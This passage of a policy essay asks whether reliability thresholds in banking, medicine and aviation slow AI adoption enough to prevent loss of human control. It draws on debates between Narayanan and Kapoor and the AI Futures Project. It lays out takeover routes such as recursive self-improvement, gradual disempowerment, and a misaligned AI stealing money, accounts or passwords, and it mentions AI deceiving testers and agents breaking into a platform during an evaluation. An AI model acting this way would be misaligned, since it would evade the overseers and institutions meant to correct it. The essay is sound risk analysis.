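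The researchers could not judge some of the planned systems because manufacturers had not supplied details, so the report does not establish that flying with one pilot is dangerous. But the burden of proof is on whoever wants the change, and missing evidence is enough to stop it. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA needs more research and new cockpit technology before it can recommend the change.

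This is stronger evidence than the bank surveys that a threshold slows a handover. The manufacturers wanted the change and thought existing automation could support much of it, but the regulator's demand for equal safety blocked it. But the threshold may not be the only obstacle. The monitoring systems are worse than a second pilot, and Rutten and colleagues expect little economic benefit unless the limits on pilots' working hours also change.

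### What keeps activity inside the rules

An airline that dislikes EASA's answer cannot easily turn to another regulator, because its aircraft need approval wherever they fly. A company with a health product has more choice. It can seek authorisation for the product as a device, ask a state for a waiver, sell it to doctors under the exemption, or describe it as a general assistant.

| | Who has to agree | How errors come to light | Ways round the rule |
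|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems | National and European aviation authorities | Crashes, followed by public investigations | Few |
| Autonomous eye tests | The FDA | Later examinations, sometimes after years | Few, because the test needs a special camera |
| AI prescriptions in Utah | The state, while the FDA stands back | Doctors' reviews and patients' complaints | Another state or another type of product |
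| Health advice from chatbots | Nobody in advance | Rarely | None needed |

Visible failures help because they are harder for regulators to ignore. After a crash, investigators publish the cause, and every airline with the same aircraft has to respond. When a chatbot gives a patient bad advice, the patient may never find out, and nobody counts these cases.

Whether substitutes exist matters just as much, and passengers on short flights can drive instead. If safety rules made those flights much more expensive, some people would drive, which is far more dangerous per mile. Strict aviation rules could then cause more road deaths without any failure that an aviation investigator would see.

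Aviation regulators can overlook what happens under a permission they have already given. For 40 years the FAA exempted some Cessna Citation business jets from requiring a second pilot. It ended the exemption, which affected about 1,250 aircraft, in September 2026 (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). One reason it gave was "widespread noncompliance" with the conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The same problem will arise with Utah's weekly samples if the pilot programs last long enough for everyone to get used to them.

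Loan refusals resemble health advice more than aviation. Borrowers who are wrongly refused seldom find out that the decision was a mistake, and they can easily apply online to another lender under lighter rules. Payments are closer to aviation, because missing money is noticeable within days and only a limited number of institutions can connect directly to the main payment systems. A numerical limit would probably work better for an AI agent that moves money than for one that refuses loans.

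## Which routes to loss of control pass through regulated decisions

A bank that sends money to the wrong account can usually find the mistake and sometimes recover the money, but people who lost control of AI couldn't count on correcting its mistakes. A reliability threshold helps prevent loss of control only if AI has to meet it to gain power. Only some routes to loss of control involve decisions in regulated sectors such as banking and health care.

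Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for friction (everything that slows the adoption of AI) in "AI as Normal Technology," an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they argue that a capable system threatens human control only once it has power, the ability to change its environment, and that people can decide how much power to give it. The argument has three premises: people adopt AI slowly where errors have serious consequences, slow adoption limits the power that AI holds, and the delay gives people time to correct mistakes.

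### Do people adopt AI slowly where errors are costly?

In an April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. They had earlier listed about 50 ways in which institutions use predictions to make decisions about people, such as assessing insurance risk. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They gave safety as a major reason for the use of older methods, because developers struggle to anticipate everything a complex model may encounter in use.

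The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to advance very fast. They argue that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption. A hospital director may spend months deciding whether to buy a tool that predicts sepsis, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without telling anyone. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

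In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that such figures mix mundane uses with risky ones. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

Much of the gap between 76% and 12% probably comes from what each survey counted, and both figures predate much better models. The British survey of financial firms is more recent, and it supports the premise on permission to act, since far more firms let agents recommend than let them act broadly on their own. The premise looks weaker for advice, because a professional can follow a chatbot's recommendation without any institution's approval.

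*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from May 2026, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. That is true, but thresholds are part of institutions, so the objection does little to weaken the case for them. It gives more reason to doubt that the delay will last, because institutions can change their rules in a day, as American bank regulators did in April 2026.

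### Does slow adoption limit AI's power?

Narayanan and Kapoor count financial controls and safety regulations among several layers of protection against a misaligned AI system, one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They also expect institutions to try a system on unimportant tasks before giving it important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let a similar system make serious decisions.

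In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan added that agents can be general-purpose, automated or used where the stakes are high, but can currently combine only two of these properties. A bank could automate loan refusals with a purpose-built scorecard, use a general agent for loans with an officer in charge, or let a general agent book meetings by itself. It could not yet trust a general agent to decide on loans by itself. Narayanan cited tests by his own team (Rabanser and colleagues) in which reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points in about two years. He limited the claim to the present and hoped that reliability would keep improving.

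The AI Futures Project thinks this argument concerns the wrong institutions. In its forecast, the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces, none of which needs approval from a bank's model validators. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay.

Like testing, trying a system on small tasks first works badly if the system behaves well until it has something to gain. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that the people checking a model have advantages over it, such as being able to examine its internal workings. They may be right about developers, but a bank that rents a supplier's model usually can't look inside it.

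Narayanan and Kapoor's broader answer is that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, however good the idea behind the drug. This argument is persuasive wherever AI needs someone else's consent or has to wait for a physical process. But in a footnote to their 2025 reply, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

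### Do people use the extra time?

Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence is encouraging. Companies in American steamboating, mining and meatpacking competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. The safer self-driving car companies have done better commercially, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety was part of the reason.

They also discuss social media, a less encouraging example. Researchers still dispute which harms its recommendation algorithms cause, so companies lost little by neglecting safety, and regulators were slow to act. Wrongful loan refusals are more like these harms than like car crashes, because borrowers rarely discover them.

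The AI Futures Project agrees that auditing and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human ability, mainly because they give people time to find better solutions. It expects them to fail against much more capable systems. In an essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue for using the time to strengthen defences across society. They complain that governments have been reluctant to invest in this, and they blame "sclerosis" in the US federal government. On their account, then, extra time makes correction possible but not likely.

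### AI research inside AI companies

No sectoral threshold applies to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. A large American bank is expected to validate a credit scorecard before using it to decide on a van loan, but an AI company can let a model design an experiment, write the code or filter the data for the next model without outside approval. If the model introduced a subtle flaw, its successor might inherit it and pass it on to every bank that bought access. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that if AI did all of this research, small faults could build up from one model to the next until people lost control.

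It is hard to tell how much of this research AI already does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which are not independent. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. DeepMind's covers only code and implies that about 12% of changes needed no human involvement, whereas people still supervised the 26% at Anthropic.

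Even a large share of the work need not speed research up much. In discussing automated research, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does it s times as fast, overall speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does 26% of research work and does it a hundred times faster than people, research as a whole goes about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it goes about 9 times as fast, and at 99% about 50 times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, when people had little left to do, and it could come quickly. The calculation assumes that 26% of the work takes 26% of the time, which may be wrong. Still, the 1.35 figure is compatible with Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early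 Signs* (2026), the company found that its research was significantly faster with AI but did not believe it was twice as fast.

The remaining work may be the hardest to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend on computing and AI models. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and when their own reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that two papers are a small sample and that the researchers, who knew AI had written the work, may have preferred their own approach.

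Agents have improved much faster where success is easy to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test of whether models can reproduce published research. Their success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

Work inside a company can also harm people outside it. METR reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

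Legislators have begun to regulate such internal use, but without setting reliability thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of these assessments. The act applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company that trained an equally capable model with fewer operations could fall outside it.

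New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027 and puts a new oversight office inside the department that supervises the state's banks. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although makers of the most capable models must also assess risks from development. None of these laws requires a company to prove a model reliable before using it to do AI research.

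Thresholds at banks would also do little to slow this route indirectly. AI companies might earn slightly less if banks did not let agents refuse loans, but British financial firms mainly use agents for office work and coding, where thresholds seldom apply.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to loss of control in which no AI system has to rebel or even malfunction. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and strikes have less effect too. The paper compares this with states funded by oil revenue, which depend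 less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

Several pressures push society toward losing control to AI. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes AI harder to do without. Companies that profit from AI can use their profits to lobby for looser rules. For a while, people might be richer than ever and only lose some say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI systems could put land and energy to such profitable use that people could no longer afford them.

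Suppose every bank lets AI approve business loans, and more and more of the applicants are companies that AI runs. These companies repay reliably, so the banks' AI systems favour them. Each decision is correct by the bank's standard, so a validator would find nothing wrong. Yet credit would gradually move to businesses that employ few people and sell mostly to one another.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many systems together. Society would have to manage much of this risk downstream, through how it integrates AI and meets people's needs. Reliability thresholds matter more on this route than on others partly because they apply at that stage, and partly because the decisions being handed over include ones they govern, such as who gets credit or medical treatment.

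A threshold can relieve the competitive pressure too. If every bank has to keep loan officers until an AI agent meets the threshold, none loses business by keeping them. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that employers face heavy regulation when they hire people and very little when they use AI. In banking this is partly reversed, because loan officers can start deciding applications without the validation that an AI agent needs.

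Thresholds protect only parts of the economy, however. AI companions, news feeds and chatbots that help draft laws face no comparable standard of proof. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, the handover might stop while people still made most of the important decisions, though it would be risky to plan on that.

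### A date or a permanent limit?

A reliability threshold opens once a system is good enough. If AI keeps improving, any fixed standard that somebody can test will eventually be met. Suppose a loan agent is wrong in 2% of cases today and its error rate halves every year. It reaches a limit of 1 in 1,000 after log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 years. Making the limit ten times stricter adds log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 years. More generally, a limit that is k times stricter adds

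h × log₂(k)

years, where h is the time in which the error rate halves. If that takes six months, the tenfold stricter limit adds only about 20 months. Error rates may stop falling, and nobody can test for extremely rare failures at all, so a very strict standard can amount to a ban. But regulators are unlikely to hold loan agents to the standard of airliners while loan officers get 2% of decisions wrong.

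The reliability that lets a bank meet the threshold also makes the bank more dependent on AI. No bank would reorganise its lending around an agent that failed every week, but once failures are rare, it can dismiss most of its loan officers, and those who stay get out of practice. In his keynote, Narayanan warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and lose what little skill they had. An accuracy test does not protect against this dependence, because the bank passes it just as relying on the agent starts to make sense.

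*AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes an interview in which Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely, while people keep the tasks that nobody can specify. Before setting a numerical threshold for a task, a regulator has to specify the task and what counts as an error. If Narayanan is right, the decisions best suited to such thresholds are among those that AI will take over.

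Kulveit and colleagues propose rules that would not lapse as AI improved, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on the assets that AI may own. They still expect these rules to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more value a rule sacrifices, the more a firm gains by evading it, and countries that adopt the rule may fall behind those that don't. An oversight rule can also remain in force after the overseers have begun to approve everything.

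Regulators could make a threshold last longer by testing something besides accuracy. For example, a bank might have to show every year that its staff could run its lending for a week without the agent. This test would get harder to pass as the bank came to depend on the agent, whereas an accuracy test gets easier as the agent improves. Supervisors could also track how many lending decisions AI makes across the country, which a validator at one bank can't see. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a similar measure, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Both the staff test and the national tracking would cost money, and banks would have good commercial reasons to lobby against them.

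### Money, accounts and control systems

An AI system acting against its operators would probably need money, computing power or access to machinery. A reliability threshold limits only the access that people grant, so it wouldn't stop a system that steals a password. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about human attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing harm.

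Thresholds can still reduce what a misaligned system can do when it starts to misbehave. If a bank has not approved agents for payments, its lending agent would first have to break into the payment system, and staff might notice the break-in. If the bank has approved agents for payments, the lending agent may already have that access.

Caps on payments work no matter how the system gained access, as long as it can't change them. But banks set caps to protect their own finances. In the earlier example, the bank limited its agent to $500,000 a day, a loss it could survive. Suppose renting the computers to run a copy of the agent costs $30 an hour, or about $263,000 a year. Stealing one day's limit would then pay for almost two years of running the copy. If the same model worked at 20 banks with the same cap and misbehaved at all of them, it could take $10 million a day. A cap that makes sense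 for one bank may therefore be far too high to prevent loss of control.

Banks also have to identify their customers, so an AI system can't open an account in its own name. It could use a stolen identity, or pay or persuade a person to open an account for it. A customer's own AI agent might not need a new account, because it may already have her password. Cryptocurrency is less restricted because anyone can create a wallet without identification, although exchanges that convert it into ordinary currency usually have to identify their customers.

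Power stations and chemical plants often have separate safety equipment that can shut a process down whatever commands the main control software sends. Engineers designed it to prevent accidents, but it can also stop an intruder who has taken over the controls. But hackers can sometimes reach the safety equipment too, as they did in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

The AI Futures Project likens ordinary security measures to a good password, which is enough against a common criminal but useless against a national intelligence agency. It expects highly capable AI to resemble the agency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in effect that defenders will have AI too and can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. This defense depends on having tools about as good as the AI they face. Limits on payments and access would probably hinder a moderately capable AI considerably,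 but a much more capable one only a little.

### What delay is worth

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks it would likely be good to slow AI down "elegantly" and give people more time, but he sees no coordinated global slowdown. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) expects immense change, possibly within two years. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development so that society and alignment research can keep up. Thresholds instead slow adoption while development continues, so a bank that delays handing over its decisions for a year will hand them to a more capable system than it would have used before.

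The bank may at least learn from failures elsewhere while it waits. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a failure elsewhere serious enough to change how banks use agents. A three-year delay then gives the bank a 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% chance of seeing one before its own handover. If everyone waited, there would be fewer failures to learn from, which is one reason economists disagree about the best speed of adoption.

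Delay can also preserve skill, but only if people expect the delay to last. If a loan officer needs five years of training and the bank expects an AI agent to meet the threshold in three, the bank has little reason to hire trainees. Many of its officers could be close to retirement by the handover, even though the threshold had kept every decision with a person until then.

Meanwhile, people keep making errors that the AI would have avoided, 2,000 a year in the earlier example. These errors harm particular applicants now, while the benefit of waiting is a lower chance of a disaster that may never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor reject weighing the two by multiplying probabilities by losses, because estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe vary enormously and aren't based on a record of similar events. The AI Futures Project answers that uncertainty is no reason to treat a risk as zero. The case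 for thresholds depends less on this dispute than the case for a pause in AI development does, because thresholds also prevent ordinary harm from bad loans and prescriptions.

Careful institutions may fall behind. If borrowers move to lenders that use AI more freely, a careful bank shrinks and its standards apply to fewer decisions. Safer car companies did better than their rivals, but in that case customers and regulators could see the crashes.

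A long delay can also end in a sudden handover. Suppose that without a threshold, two of a country's 20 banks would adopt lending agents each year for ten years. Under a strict threshold, no agent qualifies until the sixth year, when one supplier's model passes and all 20 banks adopt it within months. On average, the banks keep their loan officers longer, but they then dismiss them at about the same time, before any bank has seen how the model behaves in a recession. A staged threshold that started with small loans would avoid much of this.

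| Route | Threshold in the way | Likely delay | Way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research inside AI companies | None from a sector regulator; company policies and some reporting duties | Little or none | None needed |
| Government and military use | Their own rules, mostly outside the thresholds for banks, medicine and civil aviation | Little from sectoral thresholds | None needed |
| Gradual handover of decisions | Validation in banks, trials in medicine, certification in aviation | Months for common, checkable decisions; years or more where failures are rare and severe | Firms under lighter rules, advice that people always follow, looser rules |
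| AI misusing access that people gave it | Approval of agents for payments, caps on amounts | Until institutions approve the access; caps can last longer | Small sums at many banks, help from people |
| AI using access that it stole | No reliability threshold; identity checks, computer security and safety equipment | No set time; depends on the AI's ability and the defenders' | Stolen identities, cryptocurrency, customers' passwords |
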